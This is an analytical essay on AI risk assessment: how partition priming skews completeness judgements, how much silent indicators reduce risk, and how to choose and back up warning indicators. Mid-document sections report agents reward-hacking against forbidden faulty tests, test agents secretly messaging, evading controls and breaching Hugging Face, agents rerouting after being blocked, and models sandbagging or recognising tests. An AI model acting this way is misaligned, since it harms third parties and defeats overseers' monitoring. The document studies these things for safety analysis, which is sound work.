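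Even the wording of a question can suggest categories. In an earlier study by Fox and Rottenstreich, students gave a median of 30% when asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. The median was 15% when the question was how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording suggests two outcomes and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of that paper's studies with 603 Americans and called the replication mostly successful. But the effects were weaker than in the original, and one judgment question and a study of real choices gave no consistent support.

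### Can the pull explain the car experiment?

Fox and Clemen claim only that the pull explains part of the error with pruned diagrams, and the car figures suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

Under the simple model, every category gets at least its equal share times w. The students gave mischief 5.1% on the full diagram, where the equal share was 14.3%, so w can't have been above about 0.36. Cutting the diagram from seven categories to four reduces the combined equal share of "other" and the missing branches from 4/7 to 1/4, a drop of 32 percentage points. With w at 0.36, the pull toward equal shares would lower "other" by at most 11 or 12 points, but the actual shortfalls were 33 and 38 points.

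For the mechanics, the pull could explain at most about 6 of the 23 points. The model is crude and assumes that the pull was equally strong for both diagrams, but the gap is wide enough that something else probably contributed, and forgetting is the obvious candidate. The business-school test doesn't count against this. People don't forget Harvard, so the test shows that the categories on the page matter even without forgetting.

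### What each explanation predicts for AI

None of these experiments asked about AI, so their application to a list of AI pathways is an inference.

If forgetting is the main problem, specialists will underestimate the risk from pathways missing from the list, especially undramatic ones such as slow economic harm. Suppose they judge the invented five-pathway list to be 86% complete, and they are as far off as the students were with the first shortened diagram. The list would then be only 53% complete. If the indicators cover none of the unlisted risk, risk-weighted coverage would be 21%, not the 34% that the specialists' estimate implies.

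If the pull towards equal shares is the main problem, the answer will depend on how finely the analyst has divided the list. Suppose a specialist believes that 40% of the risk is off the list and has a w of 0.5. The three lists below contain the same pathways, grouped differently.

| What the specialist sees | Equal share for "everything else" | Judged share off the list | Judged completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
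| 2 broad headings and "everything else" | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| 5 pathways and "everything else" | 17% | 28% | 72% |
| 20 pathways and "everything else" | 5% | 22% | 78% |

A company could therefore make its list look more complete just by dividing it more finely. The pull can also make a list look less complete. A specialist who believed that only 5% of the risk was off the list would say 11% when shown five pathways. Forgetting, by contrast, should make people underestimate the risk off the list. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing specialists the same pathways under two headings and under twenty.

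Both explanations also concern things people already know. The researchers removed branches that any driver could have named. Some of the AI risk that a list leaves out comes from pathways nobody has imagined, and better recall won't help with those.

### Asking better questions

The first precaution is to ask people to estimate the total risk before showing them the list. The car experiment supports this indirectly, since a shortened diagram lowered people's estimates of the total. But that study compared diagrams and didn't test whether asking for the total first gives a better estimate.

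Asking first can also distort answers when the event is rare. "Will AI cause a catastrophe next year?" brings to mind two outcomes, and an equal split would give each 50%. If a specialist believed the chance was 0.1%, a weight w of only 0.02 on that equal split would raise their answer to 1.1%, eleven times what they believed. The analyst could offer a familiar cause of death as a yardstick, but yardsticks distort answers too. Slovic and colleagues describe people who estimated the yearly deaths from various causes after learning the figure for either car accidents (50,000) or electrocution (1,000). The two groups' estimates differed by as much as a factor of five. Giving different specialists different yardsticks would at least reveal the distortion.

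The second precaution is to divide the pathways in more than one way. In the invented example, if splitting a pathway in two raised its judged harm by 30%, as it did in the car study, splitting B (the mass fraud) would raise risk-weighted coverage from 40% to 42%, while splitting C (the engineered pathogen) would lower it to 36%. An analyst who tries both can report the range of results or try to correct for the effect of splitting. *Interior Additivity* proposes a simple correction based on its model and gives preliminary evidence that it works, though for numerical quantities rather than lists of causes.

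The weights people give to different kinds of harm may need the same check. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which business students rated what mattered in a job. "Job security" got a weight of 0.30, but when the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the individual job, the two parts got a combined weight of 0.44. Splitting "deaths" into several kinds before asking how much they matter relative to money may increase their total weight in a similar way.

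Asking for a range rather than a single number, as structured elicitation often does, doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also depended on the categories.

The third precaution is to have people add causes before anyone judges the remainder. Dubé-Rioux and Russo tested a version of this with managers in 1988 and found that generating more causes partly solved the problem. But in Ofir's study, people who had to produce more causes gave less to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. Since this effect occurs mostly in people who know little about the subject, specialists should generate the causes, and it seems wise not to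 require a large number from them.

Having one group list causes and another judge the remainder would avoid some of this, because the second group wouldn't have just struggled to think of causes. These studies don't test this. The groups could start from the kinds of failure that Slovic and colleagues say experts tend to overlook. These include human error, slow cumulative effects, one event that disables several safeguards at once, and people taking more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected.

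New pathways should then go on the list under their own names, since the business-school test suggests that mentioning them inside "everything else" would change little. But people may assign too much probability to separate entries. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains how improbable each possible leak from a nuclear waste site is, and leaves the audience alarmed that so many things could go wrong. A long list of far-fetched AI pathways could have the same effect, so the analyst should also ask another group to judge the additions as a single category, then compare the two totals.

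## What silent indicators do and do not show

When none of a company's indicators has sounded, people tend to conclude that the risk is low. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Most of the risk lies on covered pathways.
2. If a harm on one of those pathways were coming, an indicator would already have sounded.
3. The risk on other pathways isn't growing.
4. Each pathway's share of the total stays roughly the same.

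Silence is weak evidence from the start if either of the first two premises is false, and it weakens over time if either of the last two is. *False reassurance* is the belief that risk is low because indicators are silent, when much of the risk lies on pathways they don't cover. In the invented five-pathway example, the first premise is false because the analyst's indicators cover only 40% of the listed risk. Silence still lowers the estimated risk on that 40%, and the analyst can calculate by how much.

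### How much silence lowers the risk

Pathway A, the attack on infrastructure, has a yearly probability of 2%, and its indicator has a 0.8 chance of sounding in time. In 1,000 years like this one, the attack would come in 20. The indicator would sound in 16 of those and stay silent in 4. If it never gives a false alarm, it would also be silent in the 980 years without an attack. That makes 984 silent years, with an attack in 4 of them, so silence lowers the probability from 2% to 0.41%. With prior probability p and detection chance d,

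P(harm | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Pathway | Yearly probability | Detection chance | Probability after silence | Expected harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack on infrastructure | 2% | 0.8 | 0.41% | $0.20bn |
| B: mass fraud | 20% | 0.9 | 2.4% | $0.07bn |
| C: engineered pathogen | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | $2.00bn |
| D: failure of deployed agents | 1% | 0.5 | 0.50% | $0.20bn |
| E: AI acting against its developer | 0.2% | 0 | 0.2% | $1.00bn |
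| Total | | | | about $3.5bn |

When all three indicators are silent, about 70% of the original $5.0 billion in risk remains. If the listed pathways account for only 70% of the total risk, the true starting figure is $7.1 billion. If silence is also no evidence about the unlisted pathways, $5.6 billion of that total remains, or 79%.

The 30% reduction is close to the analyst's detection-weighted coverage of 31%. When p is small, 1 − pd is almost 1, so silence reduces each pathway's expected harm by a share of roughly d. The share can never exceed d, so detection-weighted coverage is an upper limit on how much silence can reduce total expected harm.

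The analyst should also have expected silence, because all three indicators stay silent in about 80% of years if the pathways are independent. Pathways C and E account for 86% of the remaining expected harm, so a second set of indicators for A, B and D could add little.

False alarms make silence less informative. An indicator that sounds in half of all years, whether or not an attack is coming, has a detection chance of 0.5, but its silence provides no evidence. How far ahead an indicator warns also matters. If the imitation test usually gives a month's notice of a wave of fraud, its silence in January is evidence against a wave in February, but not against one in November.

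### Whether an alarm would have sounded

Repeating a test reduces the chance of a random miss, but not the chance that the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the exploit benchmark is useless for predicting A, and that it would otherwise catch every attack if the analyst ran it often enough. Silence after many runs then lowers A's probability from 2% to 0.2%, and more runs can't lower it much further.

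The detection chance also has to apply to the models that would cause the harm, and it may be lower for them than for a typical model. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer warn that highly capable models will probably be able to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, but the views are their own. If the detection chance for A were 0.3 for such models instead of 0.8, A's probability after silence would be 1.4%, more than three times the figure in the table.

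A test can also miss a danger that appears only when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was wrong and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the tests, which is called *reward hacking*, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

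When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An indicator that tested lone agents and sounded when more than 10% cheated would have stayed silent for this model.

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had.

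Some of the cheating didn't require a team. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, so a better test of single agents would have detected part of the problem. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The study is large, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, but about 80% of the agents used one model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The results are strong evidence that testing agents alone can miss ways that groups of agents can cause harm, but they don't show how often agents cause harm in these ways in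 ordinary use.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill formed a group that nobody had planned. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and got onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways to cheat on the test.

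The incident fell only partly under a category that OpenAI tracked. The company tracked hacking skill and had already rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as "High" risk for cybersecurity, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. In that sense, an indicator had already given a warning. But the agents also worked for days without supervision and got around the controls on them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, not tracked ones.

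That division had already caused a dispute. In February 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for an earlier model rated High. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. OpenAI did not track long-range autonomy, even though these safeguards for a tracked risk depended on it.

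Several experts told Nolan that the July models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. One of them acknowledged that the wording leaves room for doubt, and OpenAI did not answer the question directly. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named a different model, Astra, as the first the company had placed at that level.

The pathway was listed, though. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes loss of control among its main risks. In February 2026 a think tank published a warning scheme for loss of control that covered behaviours such as deception and taking resources without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the July incidents at Level 2 on that scheme's scale of 0 to 5. That classification was made after the incidents, and a list of worrying behaviours gives no warning unless somebody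 checks for them.

Detection seems to have been the bigger problem. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

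In late May, an internal team also saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. The detection chance therefore has to include the chance that a warning reaches someone who can act on it. If warnings about pathway B reached such a person only half the time, its detection chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and silence would leave the probability of mass fraud at 12% instead of 2.4%.

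Anthropic found similar incidents only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

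Spot checks can easily miss such rare events. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of those runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have had to read roughly 55,000.

The immediate cause also differed from OpenAI's. A misconfigured test environment had internet access, although the instructions told Claude that it had none. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. No score on a hacking benchmark would have revealed the misconfiguration.

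Indicators can also stay silent because of the limits of earlier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI reported that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had stopped trying when they reached the same obstacle. The environment may have seemed secure only because no earlier model was capable or persistent enough to get out.

Companies and regulators have since responded. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how it will disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the European Union may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026.

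### How successful safeguards reduce coverage

Companies tend to put safeguards on the pathways they monitor. Suppose safeguards cut the expected harm from A, B and D by 80%, from $2.0 billion to $0.4 billion. The listed total falls from $5.0 billion to $3.4 billion, which is an improvement, but risk-weighted coverage falls from 40% to 12% because the unmonitored pathways, C and E, still account for $3.0 billion.

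If coverage starts at c and safeguards remove a share k of the covered harm, then

new coverage = c(1 − k) / (1 − kc)

This is the silence formula with coverage replacing the prior probability and the reduction replacing the detection chance. After an 80% reduction in the covered risk, coverage stays above half only if it started above 83%.

Silence also becomes less informative once the safeguards are in place. All three indicators would be silent in about 96% of years, and their silence would leave 91% of the remaining listed harm. A company that still quoted the original 40% would be relying more heavily on its indicators even though they had become less useful.

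Risk can grow on the uncovered pathways without any change in the three indicators. If C's yearly probability rose from 0.1% to 0.18%, perhaps because a new model gave better help with biology, expected harm would rise by $1.6 billion, cancelling the entire reduction from the safeguards.

### Attackers who change routes

Safeguards can cause that growth if attackers respond by choosing another route. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised a 2006 US government model for neglecting such responses. The model estimated the risk from deliberate releases of 28 biological agents. Experts supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and the model treated those decisions as random events, like those in a natural disaster.

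The National Research Council's committee called this a fundamental problem, because terrorists watch how a country defends itself and look for weaknesses. It argued that the analysis should produce the probability of a terrorist choosing a particular attack rather than take it as an input. It also recommended against using the model for decisions until the department had corrected the model's faults. In one alternative the committee suggested, the defender invests in protection, the attacker observes this and chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever the investments have made available.

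Suppose fraudsters make $10,000 a day with cloned voices and could make $8,000 a day with forged invoices, so they all use cloned voices. A new safeguard then cuts what they can make from cloning to $5,000 a day. The fraudsters switch to invoices, and losses fall by only 20%, rather than the 50% an analyst would expect if they assumed the fraudsters wouldn't change their method. A count of cloned-voice frauds would drop to zero, which would look like complete success.

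In the five-pathway example, the safeguards prevent $1.28 billion of harm a year on A and B, the two covered pathways with human attackers. If half of that harm returned through bypass routes, the listed total would be about $4.0 billion instead of $3.4 billion. The safeguards would have reduced total harm by 19% rather than 32%, and coverage would be 10%.

Some attackers can switch routes more easily than others. Fraudsters only want money and have many ways to get it, whereas a group that wants to damage a particular power grid has fewer options. In pathway D, nobody chooses a route. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers change tactics both during an attack and from month to month, while most AI risk models describe one typical attack against a fixed defence. They suggest updating models frequently instead of making them much more complicated, though participants in their workshop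 doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

AI agents can change routes too. In early July, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI blocked one of the agents' routes to greater access and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages. By July 8, agents had found other ways to communicate and reach the internet. This is only one case, but it suggests analysts shouldn't assume a blocked AI system will stop trying.

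### What a partial list can support

An analyst who adds up the risk from an incomplete list of pathways will usually get too low a total. For this reason, participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such estimates can help people find the largest pathways and compare safeguards, but they are less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case.

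That distinction is sensible, but both parts need a qualification. A partial total is a lower bound only if the listed estimates aren't too high. If C's real probability were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the five pathways would total $3.2 billion, and the analyst's $5.0 billion could exceed the true total even if the list omits some pathways.

A partial list can also rank safeguards wrongly. Suppose one safeguard would halve the harm from A, saving $0.5 billion a year, and another would reduce the harm on every pathway by 8%. Counting only the listed pathways, the second saves $0.4 billion a year and ranks lower. But if the list covers 70% of the total harm, the second saves about $0.57 billion and is the better choice. The ranking is more reliable when both safeguards affect only listed pathways.

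Harm missing from the list can determine whether a system meets a safety limit. Suppose a regulator accepts at most $4 billion of expected harm a year. If all three indicators are silent, the listed total is about $3.5 billion, which meets the limit. But the true total meets it only if the list is at least 91% complete, so anyone who uses silence to argue that the system is acceptable is also claiming that the list is at least that complete.

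Collman and colleagues make a similar criticism of five companies' safety frameworks. They argue that the frameworks identify particular risks but don't estimate the total. They compare managing risk to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those they can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks do best at the first task, and the third is largely absent.

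One of their examples is an Anthropic policy from March 2025. It called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat carried substantial risk, but its commitments left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough. They would accept a guess at how complete the company's list was, rather than a precise estimate, if the company published the guess and improved it over time. A guess would help because a regulator could ask why the company believed its list was 91% complete rather than 70%.

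They also warn that protecting 99% of the possible routes can stop only 1% of attacks when someone is searching for gaps. That can be true of a determined attacker who can switch routes easily. It doesn't apply to accidents, since equipment fails without anyone searching for the unprotected 1%.

The reviewed frameworks date from early 2025 or before, and some have since changed substantially. But the central criticism is about the risk that remains after adding up the named risks, so even OpenAI's newer estimates for named risks don't address it.

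### Capabilities that rise together

Jackson and colleagues observe that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at creating malware will probably also be good at evading detection. If so, a test of one capability can provide some warning about another that nobody measures.

This could help with pathway E. The earlier figures were a 10% chance that any model could covertly sabotage its developer, and a 2% yearly chance that such a model would cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 70% chance that exploit scores would have jumped by now if models had this ability, and a 20% chance if they didn't.

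| Exploit scores | Chance that models can sabotage covertly | Expected harm from E |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 10% | $1.0bn |
| Flat | 4% | $0.4bn |
| Jumped | 28% | $2.8bn |

E is still uncovered under the strict definition because it doesn't require exploit writing. But flat scores would lower its expected harm by more than half. The earlier calculation assumed that silence had no effect on E, so it would have been too pessimistic.

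The reply holds if both capabilities come from the same general improvement and the monitored one arrives first or at about the same time. It fails if biological help improves a year before exploit writing, or if the indicator is already at its highest level. For example, once a company has rated a model Critical for hacking, that rating can't rise again to warn of covert sabotage.

Many causes of harm also don't depend on AI becoming more capable in general. A sycophantic model may be no more capable than its predecessor, and a company that stops requiring second approvals becomes easier to rob even if AI hasn't changed.

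Even when capabilities rise together, a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI knew that GPT-5.6 was good at hacking, and that skill also made it more likely that the model could get out of a test environment. The company still ran its hacking tests without many of the safeguards it applied to public use.

The risk can also be greater than an analyst expects if skills tend to rise together. Suppose an attack needs two skills, and each has a 50% chance of arriving this year. The chance of getting both is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always arrive together. An analyst who finds flat scores reassuring because of this correlation should also include it in the original risk estimate.

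### When partial warning is worth having

Indicators that miss most of the risk can still be worth their cost. The analyst's three indicators give a timely alarm for $1.54 billion of expected harm a year. If people can prevent half of that harm once warned, the indicators reduce expected harm by $0.77 billion a year, even though they don't help with C or E.

The benefit could disappear if silence makes people less careful. Suppose that in silent years a company relaxes its general precautions, such as restrictions on what its AI systems can access. If this raised the expected harm from C and E by 32% in those years, the extra harm would cancel the $0.77 billion benefit. If the list were 70% complete and the unlisted pathways were affected in the same way, a 19% increase would cancel it.

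Indicators that cover only some pathways are better than none if people respond to alarms and don't relax precautions on the uncovered pathways when the indicators are silent. The second condition can be hard to meet, because those precautions cost money and a long silence makes them look unnecessary. Analysts can make people less likely to relax them by reporting silence separately for each pathway, as in "no warning of A, B or D, and no indicator for C or E".

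## Choosing indicators that cover different pathways

In the invented example, an analyst with no indicator for pathways C or E would gain more coverage from a test of biological help than from a test of long autonomous operation. More of the expected harm passes through long autonomous operation than through any other capability (48%), but the analyst's existing indicators already cover two of its three pathways, A and D. Testing it would add only E and raise risk-weighted coverage from 40% to 60%. Biological help has a smaller share of the expected harm, 40%, but testing it would raise coverage to 80%.

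The useful quantity is *marginal coverage*, the expected harm from pathways that a new indicator would cover and the existing ones don't. It changes each time the analyst adds an indicator, so a fixed ranking of capabilities can't capture it. It also depends on the pathways' weights. Biological help is the better fourth indicator only if C accounts for more expected harm than E, which requires C's yearly probability to be above 0.05%.

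### The greedy rule

Mathematicians call this a weighted coverage problem. Each candidate indicator covers some pathways, each pathway has a weight, and the analyst wants the K indicators that together cover the most weight. Choosing three indicators from six candidates leaves only 20 combinations to check, but choosing ten from 40 leaves about 848 million.

The *greedy rule* is a shortcut. Take the indicator with the largest marginal coverage, recalculate the marginal coverage of the others, and repeat. For ten indicators out of 40, that takes 355 calculations. If the analyst in the example started afresh, the rule would give this:

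| Step | Indicator | Newly covered pathways | Expected harm added | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long autonomous operation | A, D, E | $2.4bn | 48% |
| 2 | Biological help | C | $2.0bn | 88% |
| 3 | Persuasion | B | $0.6bn | 100% |

The new set of three indicators covers all the listed risk, up from 40% for the original three. In the original set, exploit writing added no coverage because it and persuasion both cover pathway A.

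The rule can miss the best combination of indicators. In another invented example, two pathways carry $3 billion of the risk each and two carry $2 billion each. Indicator X covers both larger pathways. Y and Z each cover one larger and one smaller pathway, with no overlap between them. An analyst who can choose two indicators and follows the rule would take X first, covering $6 billion, and then add Y or Z for a total of $8 billion. Choosing Y and Z would cover all $10 billion.

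There is a limit to how badly it can go. Suppose the best possible set of three indicators covers an amount V. Whatever the analyst has chosen so far, adding all three of those indicators would bring the total to at least V, so at least one of them must close a third or more of the remaining gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much as that one does. Each step therefore leaves at most two-thirds of the gap, and three steps leave at most (2/3)³, or about 30%. For K indicators,

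greedy coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/K)^K] × best possible coverage

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 70% of the best achievable coverage with three indicators and at least 65% with ten. The guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of indicators, K, grows. If the best three indicators could cover only half the risk, the greedy three might cover as little as 35% of the risk.

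Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) proved in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* that no method with a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more for problems of this type. With more computation, the analyst can try every candidate as the first choice and complete each set greedily, which raises the guarantee from 70% to 83% for three indicators and from 65% to 69% for ten. In the case above, this would have found Y and Z.

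All of this assumes diminishing returns, meaning that an indicator never adds more coverage to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. A pathway that attackers can complete with either of two skills breaks this assumption, because monitoring one skill covers nothing unless the analyst also monitors the other. Suppose such a pathway accounts for $5 billion of the risk, and every other candidate indicator covers $0.1 billion. If the analyst can choose only two indicators, the greedy rule would pick two of the small ones and cover $0.2 billion, or 4% of what the pair would cover. The analyst can avoid this by also entering the pair as a single candidate that takes up two places.

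### How people have chosen warning signs

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made an early attempt to choose AI indicators systematically, reasoning that time and attention for tracking progress are limited. In their method, experts list the milestones that lead to an event of concern, then draw arrows from each milestone to the others it helps bring about. A "canary" is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck on the way to something very significant. To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone took limitations of AI that 25 experts had described in interviews and drew the arrows themselves. One of their three canaries for human-level AI was flexible memory, which they thought would make several kinds of learning possible.

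Counting arrows has the same weakness as counting pathways. In the five-pathway example, it would select long autonomous operation, which is on three pathways, and persuasion, which is on two. Together they cover 60% of the risk. The other four capabilities tie at one pathway each, though only biological help would add coverage. The bottleneck rule would probably select biological help, since pathway C is the most harmful and can't happen without it.

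*Artificial Canaries* recommends a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a major change is worse than watching a few milestones that turn out not to matter. That is sensible when watching takes little effort, but if the set is limited to a fixed number of indicators, every doubtful canary displaces another indicator. The method also assumes some delay between the canary and the event it warns of, and somebody must have identified that event before the method can be used.

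*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sets out five criteria for a "tripwire", a capability that should trigger strong safeguards. The capability should have a plausible route to harm, be hard to make safe, and have very high damage potential (a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion). It should also be specific enough to guide test design and have a chance of arriving fairly soon. Of the six capabilities the paper lists, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the other two are persuasion and the automation of AI research.

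These criteria apply to each capability separately, so two tripwires could meet all five and still cover the same pathways. But Karnofsky left some capabilities out because another tripwire would serve as a proxy or early warning for them. For example, automated AI research stands in for automated research in many other fields. This is an informal use of marginal coverage, and it works only if the capabilities rise together.

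Anthropic had built its safety policy around similar thresholds. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that these thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

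The 40 points in the example assume that the test of biological help can still distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Models might already pass a simple pass-or-fail test of autonomous operation, given that OpenAI's agents worked for days without supervision in July 2026, and an indicator is useful only if its result can still change. Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Limit evals are a good solution, but they are slow and expensive, so an analyst with a fixed budget should compare marginal coverage per dollar rather than per indicator.

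The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but it doesn't fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. Hacking and persuasion, which were on Karnofsky's list, have no separate threshold. In the example, working indicators for the four thresholds would cover C and E, which account for 60% of the expected harm and all of the harm above the $100 billion limit.

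### Breadth or backup

So far, a pathway with any indicator has counted as fully covered. Suppose each indicator has a 70% chance of giving a timely alarm, and that indicators fail independently. This 70% replaces the earlier detection chances so that the two sets are comparable. Pathway A needs both persuasion and long autonomous operation, so the new set has two indicators on it, and the chance of at least one timely alarm is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The other four pathways have one indicator each, so their chance is 70%. Overall, the new set gives a timely alarm for $3.71 billion of expected harm, or 74% of the total, compared with 32% for the original set.

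With every listed pathway covered, a fourth indicator can only be a backup. These are the options:

| Fourth indicator | Pathways it backs up | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second test of biological help | C | 8.4 points |
| Second test of long autonomous operation | A, D, E | 7.1 points |
| Covert sabotage | E | 4.2 points |
| Second test of persuasion | A, B | 3.8 points |
| Agent unreliability | D | 1.7 points |
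| Exploit writing | A | 1.3 points |

The best choice is a second test for C, which brings the total to 83%. Testing for covert sabotage, the best option among the capabilities not yet measured, would add half as much.

Adding a second indicator to one pathway can be better than adding a first indicator to another. If each indicator works independently with probability d, a first indicator on a pathway with expected harm w adds d × w to coverage, and a second indicator on a pathway with expected harm W adds d × (1 − d) × W. The second indicator adds more when W is more than 1/(1 − d) times w. This threshold is about 3.3 if indicators work 70% of the time and 10 if they work 90% of the time, so a second indicator is more often the better choice when indicators are less reliable.

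### When indicators fail together

The case for backup indicators depends on their failing independently. Tests of AI models can fail together if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the most dangerous models do this and every test in the set misses them. If each test otherwise has an 87.5% chance of catching them, its overall chance is still 70%, but the chance that at least one test catches them cannot exceed 80%, however many tests the set contains.

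| | Independent failures | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with a timely alarm, three indicators | 74% | 72% |
| The same, with a second test for C | 83% | 75% |
| Chance that all three indicators fail | 3% | 20% |

The average for the three indicators hardly changes, so the problem is easy to miss. But the second test for C now adds only 3.5 points, and there is a one-in-five chance that all three indicators fail at once. An indicator that fails for unrelated reasons, such as a check for suspicious orders of genetic material, would add slightly more than the second test even if it worked only 30% of the time.

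The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model frequently said it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

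In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models, all much smaller than frontier models. Of these, 24 did better than chance at telling test transcripts from real conversations. The best scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for humans. The researchers also gave 35 models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18% of the requests when they were presented plainly, 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when it said that the situation was real.

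These figures show that framing changes behaviour, but not that models behave better only when they expect a test, since mentioning a real situation made them at least as careful as mentioning a grader. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's skill at spotting tests was mostly a poor guide to how it acted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It still calls awareness of being tested the blind spot of any instrument that relies on behaviour. The 20% in the example is therefore a guess and might be much too high for current models, though a figure of zero would be hard to defend.

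Indicators can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one justification for rewriting the company's policy was that crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it crossed. A company that ran ten excellent tests would have the same incentive on all of them. Having an outside body run some of those tests would make the set of indicators more independent than adding an eleventh test would.

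### Indicators late on a pathway

Capability tests measure an early step in a pathway, while other indicators measure later steps that several pathways share. For example, a bank's record of fraud losses includes thefts by cloned voice, by forged invoice, and by methods nobody has listed. Incident reports have the further advantage that a model can't avoid them by recognising a test.

Their drawback is that they warn late. Suppose people can prevent 80% of a harm after an early alarm but only 30% after a late one. The analyst has the new set of three indicators and can add either the second test for C, with independent failures, or an incident-reporting scheme that detects half of all harms as they begin, whether or not the pathway is listed. The test, which warns early, would prevent $0.34 billion of harm a year. The scheme, which warns late, would prevent $0.19 billion a year of the listed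 harm that the three indicators miss. If the list is 70% complete, the scheme would also prevent $0.32 billion a year of unlisted harm, making it the better choice. The test is better only if the list is more than about 84% complete.

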